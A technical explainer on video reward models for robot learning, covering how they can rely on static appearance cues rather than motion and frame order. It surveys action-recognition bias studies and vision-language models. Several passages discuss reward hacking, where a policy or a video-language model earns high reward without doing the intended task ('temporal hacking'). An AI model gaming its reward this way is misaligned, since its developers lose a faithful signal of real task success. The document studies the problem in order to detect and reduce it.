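# Static appearance shortcuts in video reward models and how policies exploit them

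## What a video reward model sees and how a policy is trained on it

A video reward model is a learned model that scores how well recorded behaviour fits a description of a task. Developers use the score to train, select or judge another system. Much of the work is in robotics, where rewards are hard to write by hand. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot learning to lift an object. A useful reward would grow with the object's height, but height is hard to obtain without full information about the scene. A real robot usually has only its cameras, while a simulator has the full information, including positions and contacts. A reward computed from the simulator's record instead of from images is called a ground-truth reward.

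The policy is the system being trained. In robotics, it is a controller that turns observations into arm movements, and in video generation, it is the generator, whose clips the reward model scores. A rollout is one complete execution by a policy, recorded as a sequence of frames.

For the instruction "close the drawer", a good rollout begins with the drawer open, shows a gripper reaching the front panel and pushing it, and ends with the panel flush against the cabinet. Some of this evidence is visible in single frames, such as the drawer, the gripper near it, and the shut drawer in the last frame. These are static cues. Dynamic cues are visible only across frames, and here they are that the panel moved inward and that it moved after the gripper touched it. The same frames played backwards still show the drawer and gripper, but the drawer now opens.

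Some tasks cannot be judged from a single frame. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, give the example of "move two objects apart", where the right reward depends on how close together the objects were at the start. The last frame is enough to judge whether a robot closed the drawer if the drawer starts open in every rollout. If it sometimes starts shut, the last frame cannot distinguish a robot that closed it from one that did nothing.

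*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. A model can learn such a rule when it is trained only on an easy version of the task. In a static appearance shortcut, the model relies on static cues when the correct judgment depends on dynamic ones. Evidence that a model ignores frame order does not show that a reward built on it scores real rollouts wrongly, since static cues may be enough for the task. A wrong score on a prepared video also does not show that any policy has learned to obtain that score.

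### From frames to a score

Every video reward model picks frames, turns them into numbers, combines those numbers and computes a score from the result. It can lose information about movement at any of these steps.

Video reward models accept only a limited number of frames, so each episode is sampled first. RoboCLIP stores 128 images per episode and keeps 32, the clip length its video encoder takes. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses eight. Eight frames spread evenly over a 128-step episode are about 18 steps apart, so a quick push can fall entirely between two of them. Comparing the frames before and after the push still gives a dynamic cue (the drawer was open and is now shut), but no frame shows the contact that caused the change.

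Designers also choose how much of the episode the model receives. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that take a single observation, the episode so far or a recent window of it, the complete rollout, or two states or rollouts to compare. A single observation is fast and easy to use during execution, but similar-looking states can mean different things depending on what came before. Models used online commonly take the episode so far. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) writes such a reward as r(t) = m(o₁, …, oₜ; ℓ), where m is the model, o₁, …, oₜ are the observations up to time t and ℓ is the instruction.

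An encoder then turns the frames into vectors, lists of numbers that summarise what is in the picture. An image encoder processes each frame alone, so its vectors can hold only static cues. A three-dimensional convolution uses filters that cover height, width and time together, so a filter three frames deep can respond to an edge that shifts from one frame to the next. Chen and colleagues use an encoder with three-dimensional convolutions.

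How the model combines the frames decides whether their order can matter at all. The simplest method is average pooling. If φ(xₜ) is the vector for frame t, the vector for the clip is

v = (1/T) · [φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(x_T)].

If φ processes each frame alone, then v is the same whether the clip is in its original order, reversed or shuffled, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Any score that the model computes from v is also unchanged. The model's order sensitivity, which is how much its output changes when the same frames are reordered, is therefore exactly zero. Such a model cannot tell closing from opening when the two clips contain the same frames. This was a respectable design for a long time. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues observed in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (2017) that combining image-network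 features from individual frames gave good results on the action-recognition datasets of the time, because a single cropped image was often enough to predict the label.

Recent reward models use a transformer instead. It cuts the frames into patches, converts the patches to tokens, and combines information across tokens through attention layers. Position codes mark the order of the frames. The model can therefore use frame order, but the architecture does not guarantee that it will learn to. Robometer adds a causal mask, which restricts each position to information from itself and earlier positions, so the score at the fifth frame cannot depend on the sixth.

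The readout turns the combined vector into a score. It may apply a small neural network (a "head") to the vector, multiply the vector by another that encodes the instruction, or use the probabilities that a language model gives to certain words in its answer.

### What the score measures

The word "reward" covers outputs with quite different meanings. Five of them recur in this field:

| Output | Form | What it would mean for "close the drawer" |
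|---|---|---|
| Success probability | A number from 0 to 1 | How likely it is that the drawer has been closed as asked |
| Similarity | A product of two vectors | How well the rollout matches a sentence, or a video of someone closing a drawer |
| Progress | A number from 0 to 1, often one per frame | How far along the closing is |
| Pairwise preference | A choice between two rollouts | Which of two attempts was the better one |
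| End-of-episode grade | A whole number, such as 1 to 5 | How nearly the finished attempt met the request |

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by what their outputs estimate rather than by architecture. It groups similarity scores, end-of-episode grades and success probabilities in one family because they all concern the outcome. Progress and preference each have their own family. Another family covers time-related values, such as the seconds left until completion, and a hybrid family covers models that return several kinds of output.

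A success probability of 0.5 means the model is unsure whether the drawer is shut, while a progress score of 0.5 means it judges the drawer to be half shut. A preference only ranks attempts, so the better of two may still have left the drawer open. Similarity is the loosest of the five, because showing a drawer can make a clip resemble the phrase "closing a drawer", as can showing it close.

### From action classifiers to rewards

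The first systems in this line evaluated behavior using models that label human actions. The dataset behind these models was Something-Something, which contains short clips of crowd workers acting out caption templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]" with objects of their own choice. Goyal and colleagues left the object slot open so that the label would describe the action. They argued that a robot could more readily learn that doors open if its features already separated opening from closing. Their 2017 version held 108,499 clips, each about four seconds long, in 174 classes. The second version holds 220,847 clips under 174 labels, according to *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), and some of these labels differ by direction of movement.

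Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues (2020), in *Concept2Robot*, used an action classifier as a reward. The robot attempted a task in simulation, the classifier scored how much the video looked like that task, and reinforcement learning raised the score. They trained one policy for each of 78 tasks this way, then trained a single policy to imitate them all. Chen and colleagues, who used the system as a baseline, describe the reward as the score of the target class in a 174-way classifier trained on Something-Something clips and no robot video. For the drawer, the relevant class would be "closing something". This score is high when that label fits the clip better than the other 173, which is not quite the same as the drawer being shut.

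Chen and colleagues instead trained a model, the Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD), to score whether two videos show the same task. DVD uses Concept2Robot's video encoder, already trained on Something-Something, and keeps it fixed. Training updates only a small network on top, using triples of videos. Two of the videos share a task label, and their score should be high. The third shows a different task, and its score against the first should be low. On average, half of the training videos come from robots and half from people. At test time, a video of a person closing a drawer can then specify the task for a robot.

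DVD's three target tasks in simulation were closing an open drawer, turning a faucet to the right and pushing a cup away from the camera. To choose its movements, the robot sampled many action sequences, used a second learned model to predict the frames each would produce, scored every predicted clip against the human video and executed the sequence whose clip scored highest. In unfamiliar versions of the scene, training on both human and robot video raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on average compared with robot video alone.

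RoboCLIP used no robot data to train its reward model. Sontakke and colleagues used S3D, a video-and-text model trained on instructional clips of people (the HowTo100M dataset), without further training. S3D encodes the 32 sampled frames of an episode as one vector and the task description, such as "robot closing green drawer", as another. The policy gets a reward of zero at every step except the last, where it gets the dot product of the two vectors. A video demonstration can replace the text, in which case both vectors come from the video encoder. On simulated tasks, before any training on the true reward, policies trained on these rewards performed two to three times as well as those from competing imitation methods.

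All three systems were built when robotics had little robot video to train on. The reward models of 2026 are general vision-language models adapted with large collections of robot recordings. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text.

### Two current interfaces: Robometer and RoboReward

Robometer builds on Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues insert a progress token after each of the eight frames. Two heads take the model's internal state at each of these tokens as input. One outputs progress, and the other outputs the probability that the task is complete. When the input contains a second rollout, an extra token at the end feeds a third head, which outputs a preference between the two rollouts.

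For a successful demonstration, the training targets depend only on a frame's position in the sequence. The progress target at frame t of T is t/T, so with eight evenly spaced frames it rises from 1/8 to 1. The success target is 0 at every frame except the last, where it is 1. The training set of about a million trajectories also includes failed attempts, and the training procedure adds mismatched instructions and partly reversed clips.

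A user of Robometer must choose which of these numbers to use as the reward. In *CRITICHACK*, a study of policies trained on visual rewards, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the model eight frames of a finished rollout and use the success probability at the last frame. The reward for the whole episode is then a single number between 0 and 1. The earlier frames can influence this number because the last position can draw on all of them, but whether they do depends on what the model has learned.

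RoboReward gives a grade. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL at two sizes, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to watch a rollout and return a whole number from 1 to 5:

1. No success: the final state shows no change that bears on the goal.
2. Minimal progress: there is a small change towards the goal, but not enough.
3. Partial completion: progress is good, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
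4. Near completion: the region and the intent are right, and one minor requirement is missing.
5. Perfect completion: the final state meets every requirement.

They chose this format after a simulation experiment in which they trained reward models to predict binary success, continuous progress or progress in five steps. Policies trained with either progress model did nearly as well as policies trained on the ground-truth reward, but those trained with the binary success model did markedly worse. Five steps worked as well as a continuous scale and were easier for people to annotate consistently.

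The rubric in the prompt that Lee and colleagues used to generate training examples includes the instruction to "judge only the final state without time limits". The language model that described each video for this purpose received one frame per second and was asked to pay special attention to the last. A reward model trained on the resulting labels therefore learns to grade how a video ends. This is sensible for many household tasks, such as shutting a drawer, where the method doesn't matter. But the grade also depends on the starting state, because the lowest grade refers to "change", which is only visible by comparison with the start.

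Luo and colleagues use the expected value of the grade, which gives a finer signal than a single grade. If the model puts half its probability on 4 and half on 5, the expected grade is 4.5. They then rescale the expected grade to the range from 0 to 1.

### Selection, filtering and reinforcement learning

Selection is the mildest use of a score. The reward model scores several candidate rollouts or plans, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one, as in DVD's search over predicted clips. Only the ranking matters, so doubling every score would not change the choice.

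In filtering, a developer scores a collection of recorded rollouts with the reward model, keeps those above some threshold, and trains a policy to imitate them. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues use Robometer this way to clean datasets for imitation learning. Because there is a threshold, the level of the scores matters somewhat, as well as their order, but the recordings already exist and do not change in response to the scores.

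In reinforcement learning, the policy produces a batch of rollouts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. The adjusted policy then produces the next batch. In the main experiments of Luo and colleagues, one training run consists of 40 such rounds with 126 episodes each, or 5,040 scored rollouts. Rewards often arrive only at the end of an episode, partly because, as Gumbsch and colleagues note, querying the reward model once per episode saves a great deal of computation. All of the arm's movements in that episode then share a single score.

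Lee and colleagues tried this on a physical robot arm instructed to pull out a drawer. The initial policy succeeded in 10% of 20 trials. It succeeded in 80% after training on RoboReward's grades, compared with 90% after training on a person's verdicts.

Liang and colleagues conclude in their survey that how accurate a reward model needs to be depends on its use. Selection only requires the model to rank the candidates correctly. In reinforcement learning, the policy optimizes against the reward, and stronger optimization requires a more faithful reward.

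A common way to limit that pressure is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Instead of the average reward alone, the algorithm maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the initial policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average, over rollouts of the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each rollout than the initial policy did. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it becomes infinite if the new policy does something that the initial policy never would.

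Suppose that the initial policy closes the drawer in 20% of its rollouts, that the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that training changes only the proportion of the two. Raising the success rate to 80% gives a KL of about 0.83. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.42, and the total, expected reward minus the penalty, rises from 0.20 to 0.38. At 100% success, the KL is 1.61 and the penalty is 0.80, so the total falls back to 0.20. The optimal success rate is between 20% and 100%. The best policy keeps the initial policy's behaviours and reweights them by their reward, using a formula called the exponential tilt. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it is the same for a given shift in behaviour whether the reward that caused the shift was right or wrong.

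## How action classifiers recognise videos without using temporal order

Concept2Robot took its reward from an action classifier, and DVD and RoboCLIP reused encoders trained on videos of human activity. Whether such an encoder responds to the order of events depends heavily on its training videos and their labels. From 2018 onwards, several computer-vision groups measured how much of the standard action-recognition datasets a model could solve from static cues. Most of the networks they tested are now several generations old, but the datasets explain how the shortcut arises.

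### Why one frame is often enough

The usual benchmarks were UCF101, with 13,320 clips in 101 classes, and Kinetics, with about 300,000 clips in 400 classes. Their labels name whole activities, such as playing the piano or walking a dog, which people usually do in typical places with typical equipment. Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, point out that "playing piano" is the only UCF101 class that shows pianos, so a classifier can identify it by detecting a piano. A basketball dunk and soccer juggling involve very different movements, but a classifier can separate them by telling a court from a field. An image network that received three frames per video reached 85.1% accuracy on UCF101.

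Training favours static appearance cues because they are easy to learn and already reduce the loss. An action classifier usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If a visible piano is enough for it to give the correct label, "playing piano", a probability of 0.95, the loss on that clip is about 0.05. Learning how a pianist's hands move could lower the loss by at most that amount. Many video networks also start from weights trained on photographs, so they can recognise pianos before training on any video.

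Ordinary testing does not expose the problem, because the test clips come from the same source as the training clips and contain the same coincidences. Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, demonstrated this by giving each digit in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, its own typical colour and training a small network on the coloured images. The network scored well on coloured test images, but when colour had been the strongest clue in training, its accuracy on the original grey images fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing, and training on more digits coloured in the same way would not have helped.

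The Something-Something dataset avoids much of this problem because its labels name the action without specifying the object. Clips of covering and uncovering can show the same objects in the same room and differ only in whether the object is covered at the end or at the start.

### Removing motion from the test videos

In *What Makes a Video a Video*, Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) tested how much a trained C3D classifier used the motion in a clip. C3D is a network with three-dimensional convolutions that takes 16 frames at a time. In the simplest test, they replaced the 16 frames with 16 copies of one of them, and accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics.

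That result is weaker evidence that C3D used motion than it seems, because freezing a clip changes more than the motion. C3D had trained only on moving clips, so frozen ones were unfamiliar input. The copied frame might also have shown little of the action, for example if the skater had left the picture.

Huang and colleagues corrected for both problems without altering C3D. They trained a second network, the generator, to turn a single frame into a 16-frame clip. Its training used no action labels, only the features that C3D computes from real clips, which it learned to reproduce. The generator could therefore add movement typical of such a picture, but it had no information about what happened in the video. A selector then tried different frames from the original clip and kept the one that produced C3D's most confident prediction. Because it scored each frame separately, it could not use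 their order.

With both corrections, accuracy from a single frame came within 6 percentage points of the original on UCF101 and within 5 on Kinetics. For about 40% of the UCF101 classes and 35% of the Kinetics classes, the difference was below one point. The real motion mattered least for classes such as walking a dog and most for classes such as push-ups.

Huang and colleagues present the 6 and 5 points as upper limits on how much the real motion contributed. C3D did far worse on frozen clips, so it needed some motion in its input, but motion guessed from a still picture worked nearly as well as real motion. Such a guess cannot reveal whether someone is opening or closing a half-open drawer.

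### Classes that people cannot name from shuffled frames

A test on one network cannot show whether the dataset made motion unnecessary or the network was bad at using it. *Only Time Can Tell* (Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested people. Each video's frames appeared either in the original order or shuffled. Shuffled frames alternated between the left and right of the screen, which removed any impression of movement, much like a slide show. Viewers chose each video's label from 5 to 15 similar options, such as cooking activities for a cooking video.

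A class counted as temporal if people named it correctly more than 70% of the time in the original order and their accuracy dropped after shuffling by more than 40 percentage points for Kinetics or more than 60 for Something-Something. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues added classes that people often confused with these to form Temporal-50, which contains 32 of the 400 Kinetics classes and 18 of the 174 Something-Something classes. Accuracy on ski jumping fell by 73 points because viewers confused it with other kinds of skiing. Accuracy on sneezing fell by 47 points, and sneezing became hard to tell from yawning or blowing one's nose.

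Something-Something had the larger share of classes that needed temporal order, as it was designed to, but people could still name many of its actions from shuffled frames. Its temporal classes include "Moving something towards the camera" and "Moving something away from the camera", which resemble the cup-pushing task that Chen, Nair and Finn gave their robot. Folding something and pouring something into something are in the comparison set, Static-50, whose classes were almost as easy to recognise after shuffling. A half-folded shirt or a tilted jug is usually enough to identify these actions. One class, in which someone lifts one end of an object and lets it drop, appears in both the temporal and static sets.

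Sevilla-Lara and colleagues then scored networks by their average accuracy on the temporal classes minus their average accuracy on the static ones. I3D, a three-dimensional network that starts from filters trained on photographs, had the best ordinary accuracy of the networks tested, at 51.5%, but a temporal score of only 3.6. R3D, trained only on video, had an accuracy of 50.5% and a temporal score of 5.2. Training on photographs first seems to have helped I3D more on the static classes than on the temporal ones.

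Their most direct evidence that the training data matter comes from an experiment with two copies of the same network. They trained one copy on 40 temporal classes and the other on 40 static classes, then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on ten new classes. The two did about equally well on new static classes, but the copy trained on temporal classes did much better on new temporal classes. Shuffling the frames at test time also hurt its performance much more than the other copy's. Because the architecture was the same, the difference in order sensitivity came from the training videos.

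### Measuring static bias in a dataset

Li and colleagues proposed a number for how far a dataset can be solved with a particular kind of information. They take a network trained for another purpose, such as recognising objects in photographs, and freeze it. They train a simple linear classifier to predict the action from its features, and compare the accuracy M with the accuracy M_rnd expected from guessing:

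B = log(M / M_rnd).

A dataset might contain 100 clips of drawers, 50 labelled "opening" and 50 labelled "closing". Of the opening clips, 45 show a kitchen and 5 a bedroom, and the proportions are reversed for the closing clips. A classifier that uses only the room can label every kitchen clip "opening" and every bedroom clip "closing", and be right 90% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so B is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If each label had the same mix of rooms, B would be zero.

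Li and colleagues computed B for features trained to recognise objects, scenes and attributes of people. The table gives some of their results. Its last column gives the accuracy implied by each object score, calculated from the formula.

| Dataset | Classes | Object bias | Scene bias | Accuracy implied by object bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 1.39 | 74% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 4.09 | 76% |
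| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 23% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 9% |

Because B measures accuracy relative to guessing, its highest possible value grows with the number of classes. Kinetics has a higher object score than UCF101, although object features classify far fewer Kinetics clips correctly. KTH and Diving48 have almost the same score, but object features classify KTH clips almost perfectly and barely help with Diving48.

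Li and colleagues built the Diving48 dataset to have little static bias. It contains 18,404 clips of competitive dives in 48 classes, which differ in take-off, somersaults, twists and body position. Every clip shows much the same board, pool and spectators. C3D's accuracy rose from 11.5% with 8 frames to 27.6% with 64. A longer clip shows more of the dive, which the classifier had to use on this dataset.

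REPAIR uses a measure that allows for the number of classes:

B = 1 − R* / H(Y).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any features, and R* is the lowest average cross-entropy that a linear classifier can reach from the static features. B ranges from 0, when the features give no information about the label, to 1, when they fully determine it. In the drawer example, the label starts with one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the room leaves 0.47 bits, so B is 0.53.

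Keeping only a subset of the clips can remove the bias. The subset could contain the ten clips in the less usual room for their label, plus five opening clips in kitchens and five closing clips in bedrooms. The room would then no longer help predict the label, but 80 of the 100 clips would be discarded. Li and Vasconcelos automated this choice by giving each clip a weight. Their method alternates between training a classifier on static features and adjusting the weights, raising them for clips the classifier gets wrong and lowering them for clips it gets right. The clips with the largest weights form the new dataset.

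They then compared networks on these reduced datasets and on random subsets of the same size. Averaged across UCF101, Kinetics and a third dataset, HMDB51, a network that processed each frame alone lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy, while I3D lost about 12. The frame-by-frame network beat a network that used differences between successive frames on the full UCF101, but did worse than it once half the clips were removed, so accuracy on the full dataset was a poor guide to which network modelled motion better.

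Training on the reduced datasets also slightly increased order sensitivity. Li and Vasconcelos ran Something-Something clips forwards and backwards through I3D and measured the distance between the two feature vectors. For I3D trained on UCF101, the average distance rose from 1.76 to 1.96 when they kept only the least static quarter of the training clips. With a random quarter, it was 1.78. For I3D trained on Kinetics, it rose from 3.67 to 3.83. A greater distance does not guarantee that the classifier would label the two clips differently.

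### Background, object and informative frame

"Static bias" covers at least three shortcuts. A classifier can rely on the background, an object, or a single informative frame, and removing one shortcut can leave the others in place. In the drawer example, the background is the kitchen, the object is the drawer, and the informative frame is the last one, which shows the drawer shut.

A classifier can use the background as a shortcut, recognising an action from the place where it happens. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) correctly classified 59.7% of UCF101 clips using only features from a scene-recognition network. They tried to remove scene information from a video network's features by adding two terms to its usual training loss. The first trained the network to produce features from which an attached scene classifier could not identify the scene. The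 second used clips in which every person was covered with a plain patch, and trained the network to be as uncertain as possible about the action, because the people performing it were hidden.

The scene classifier's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 2.9%. After further training on other datasets, the network also recognised actions somewhat better than one without the additions, with an accuracy of 20.5% compared with 18.0% on Diving48, and 84.5% compared with 83.5% on UCF101. Choi and colleagues found that the relative gain was smaller where scene bias was larger, with a correlation of −0.90, although the data points came from only three datasets. They addressed only scene bias and left object bias for later work.

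A classifier that uses an object shortcut recognises an action from the equipment involved. Covering the people in a video does not remove this shortcut, because a tractor, for example, is still visible when its driver is covered. *Mimetics* (Weinzaepfel and Rogez, 2019) removed both the equipment and the usual setting by collecting videos of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions. People can usually recognise mimed actions, but the best three-dimensional networks of the time did poorly. A small network that took body poses as input did surprisingly well by comparison. In another example from the paper, a standard network labelled a video on a soccer field as shooting a goal, whatever the person was doing.

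Miming is an ambiguous test for a reward model, though. Poor results on *Mimetics* show that a network cannot recognise a gesture without its props, which is a real weakness. But someone who mimes bowling is not bowling, so it can be correct not to classify the mime as the real action. Similarly, a reward model should give no credit to a robot that makes the motion of closing a drawer in empty air. Something-Something has separate labels for some pretended actions, such as "Pretending to turn something upside down".

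A classifier can still rely on a single informative frame when neither the background nor the objects identify the action, because a person's posture at the right moment may reveal it. Huang and colleagues tested how much the choice of frame could improve C3D's accuracy. They used the correct label to pick a frame that C3D classified correctly, if there was one. On Kinetics, C3D's accuracy was 11 points higher with a single frame chosen this way, plus generated motion, than with the original video. Some of that gain comes from having many tries at each clip. Huang and colleagues saw nothing special in the chosen frames and suggested a possible link to adversarial examples, which are inputs that change a network's answer through details people do not notice.

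These shortcuts are also hard to measure separately. In the RESOUND results, the object, scene and person scores for any one dataset were close together. A network trained to recognise objects also picks up information about the place, and a scene network can recognise a kitchen by its stove. A high scene score therefore does not prove that a classifier uses the background rather than the objects in front of it.

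### Information inside the network

A classifier's answers may depend mostly on static cues even though some of its layers contain information about movement. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022) introduced a way to test whether individual channels, the separate outputs of a layer, encode dynamics or appearance. It uses some pairs of videos that show the same movement in different visual styles, and others that have the same frame content but different dynamics. Mutual information measures how much a channel's response to one video in a pair reveals about its response to the other. A high value suggests that the channel encodes dynamics if the pairs share movement, or appearance if they share frame content. Kowal (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, applies the idea to any hidden layer and also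 studies channels that encode both.

When a reward model reuses an existing encoder, it matters which layers retain dynamic information. Huang and colleagues tried to reconstruct a video from the features in a late layer of C3D and recovered the spatial content but no visible motion. The small network on top of DVD's fixed encoder could use only the dynamic information left in the encoder's output.

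### Measuring a classifier's static bias in 2025

Later work measures the shortcut by editing test videos. Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, used a toolkit that makes three versions of each clip. One removes the people and fills in the gaps, another keeps the people against a plain colour, and the last places them on the background of a clip from a different class. Four measures follow:

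- The background-only ratio is accuracy on clips without people, divided by accuracy on the originals.
- The human-only ratio is the same calculation for people on a plain background.
- Swapped-background accuracy is how often the classifier still names the person's action on the new background.
- Background error is the share of wrong answers on swapped clips that name the action from the clip that supplied the background.

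Their baseline was TimeSformer, a video transformer that received eight frames per clip. To reduce its bias, they trained it alongside a second copy that could not rely on real motion because it received either shuffled frames or one frame repeated eight times. A penalty on statistical dependence pushed the main network's features away from those of the second copy. They also adapted Choi and colleagues' scene loss, which in the version below began after 15 passes through the training data.

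*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) had proposed the general approach and suggested ordinary image networks as a possible static model for video. The approach is attractive because nobody has to list the misleading backgrounds and objects in advance.

The results below are percentages. Temporal-32 is the Kinetics part of Temporal-50.

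| Measure | Temporal-32, baseline | Temporal-32, debiased | UCF101, baseline | UCF101, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original clips | 80.9 | 73.9 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Background-only ratio | 77.0 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 60.9 |
| Human-only ratio | 23.4 | 26.5 | 28.9 | 39.1 |
| Swapped-background accuracy | 9.6 | 14.6 | 19.6 | 25.5 |
| Background error | 36.3 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 27.5 |

The baseline's background-only ratio on Temporal-32 means that it classified about 62% of clips correctly with the people removed. This is surprisingly high for classes that people found hard to recognise without frame order. It is probably because people chose among similar activities, such as different kinds of skiing, while the classifier chose among all 32 classes. It can tell drumming from ice hockey by the surroundings. The "background" here also includes objects, since the drums remain when the drummer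 is removed.

Debiasing reduced this reliance on both datasets but lowered accuracy on Temporal-32 by seven points. The debiased classifier still usually failed when the background changed. Some of these failures may come from the editing itself, because a person pasted into another scene looks odd. Kobayashi and colleagues similarly doubt that the human-only ratio is a suitable measure, because the plain backgrounds are unlike anything in training.

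None of the four measures changes the order of the frames, so a classifier that recognised a posture from one frame could do well on all of them. The measures can show that a classifier has stopped relying on the background, but not that it has started to use temporal order. Testing whether it does requires reordering the frames, and the same test is useful for reward models.

### When a static cue is legitimate evidence

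A reasonable objection to this literature is that static cues are evidence. Most people on a basketball court are playing basketball, and a classifier that ignored the court would make more mistakes. Li and colleagues accept this, writing that there is "nothing intrinsically wrong about biases". Their concern is that a biased dataset gives misleading comparisons between methods. The seven points lost on Temporal-32 came from discarding evidence that was useful on those test clips. Discarding such evidence makes little sense if a classifier will only be used on videos like its training videos.

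Bahng and colleagues define a bias as a cue that often occurs with a label but can change without changing the label. A model should be able to do without such cues. For example, many photographs of frogs show swamps, but a frog in a desert is still a frog. Likewise, the room is a bias for the label "closing a drawer", because the action is the same in a bedroom as in a kitchen.

If the instruction is "close the drawer" and the robot closes a cupboard, it has failed, so a reward model must identify the object. It must also take the drawer's final position into account. Both cues are static and relevant to the task, even when they aren't enough to determine whether the robot succeeded. A model that learned to ignore everything visible in a single frame would lose evidence needed to judge success.

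A cue such as the room stops being useful when its connection with the label changes. *Mitigating Representation Bias in Action Recognition* reports that models with excellent benchmark results do poorly on videos with rare scenes or objects. In robot training, the connection can break even in a familiar room. When a robot attempts one task a hundred times at the same table, every rollout has the same background and usually the same objects, so these cues cannot separate successes from failures, though they can still raise the score of every attempt. The policy also produces the videos that the reward model scores, so as the policy changes, a cue that once appeared with success may start to appear in failed attempts.

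## Frame order in the video-language models that reward models are built on

Robometer and RoboReward both start from Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, and fine-tune it on robot recordings. If Qwen3-VL ignores frame order, the reward models can learn to use it only from the robot data, and labels that depend on the last frame provide little training signal for this.

Doubt about whether models use frame order predates these video-language models. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (Sadhu and Cooper, 2026) traces it to Buch and colleagues (2022) and to Lei, Berg and Bansal (2023). Those studies used single frames and shuffled frames to show that models could often solve video-language benchmarks without information about time. In newer measurements, shuffling barely affects a model's accuracy on some tests but reduces the same model's accuracy to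 chance on others.

### Spotting danger in real footage

*RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,648 clips of traffic, protests, arson and ships. The risky clips stop before the accident or violence begins, and a model must classify each clip as risky or not. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of risky clips a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The last column gives the F1 score for answering "risk" every time, calculated from the numbers of risky and non-risky clips.

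| Clips | Original order | Shuffled | Halves swapped | Reversed | Always "risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crash | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Protest | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Arson | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Cruise collision | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Changing the frame order lowered scores by at most 0.03 and sometimes raised them slightly. The last frame alone generally worked about as well as the full clip, and the first frame worked less well. Luo, Prabhu and colleagues conclude that the models depend on a few striking frames near the end and make little use of how the danger develops. Giving the models ten frames per second instead of one barely changed the results for car crashes.

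The last column weakens this conclusion, because shuffling cannot much lower the scores of models that do no better on this measure than a constant answer. The last frame is also good evidence, because it comes just before the incident. People scored between 0.96 and 0.98, so the clips contain enough information, but the test does not show how much of it lies in the order of the frames.

### Temporal hacking

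*Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* (2025) offers an explanation of how these multimodal large language models (MLLMs) come to depend on a few frames. They learn largely from captioned videos, and training rewards them for predicting the caption. A caption such as "a woman cooks dinner" fits almost any frame of its clip, so a model can predict it from one frame. The paper calls this temporal hacking, by analogy with reward hacking, because the model earns reward for matching the caption without doing the intended task of understanding the whole video.

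The paper's measure of the problem, temporal perplexity, compares how well a trained model predicts a caption from one random frame and from the full video:

temporal perplexity = loss with one frame − loss with the full video.

The loss is cross-entropy, averaged over the caption's tokens. Suppose the loss for the caption "a hand closes a drawer" is 1.3 with one frame and 1.2 with all of them. The temporal perplexity is the difference, only 0.1, because the other frames hardly helped. A caption that describes someone opening the drawer, taking out a spoon and closing the drawer again might have losses of 2.0 and 1.3, for a temporal perplexity of 0.7.

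Models fine-tuned on clips with higher temporal perplexity did better on several video benchmarks, and their attention covered more frames. Adding clips with low temporal perplexity did not help, which could explain earlier reports that video models sometimes get worse with more training data.

The proposed remedy trains a model to follow people and objects through a clip. The model receives a subject's position, appearance or action in a few frames and must predict the rest of its path. This training raised accuracy on MVBench, a general video benchmark, from 54.6% to 58.8%. An equal amount of ordinary video data raised it to 57.7%, so most of the gain may come from more data. On two other benchmarks, the tracking data raised accuracy while the ordinary data lowered it.

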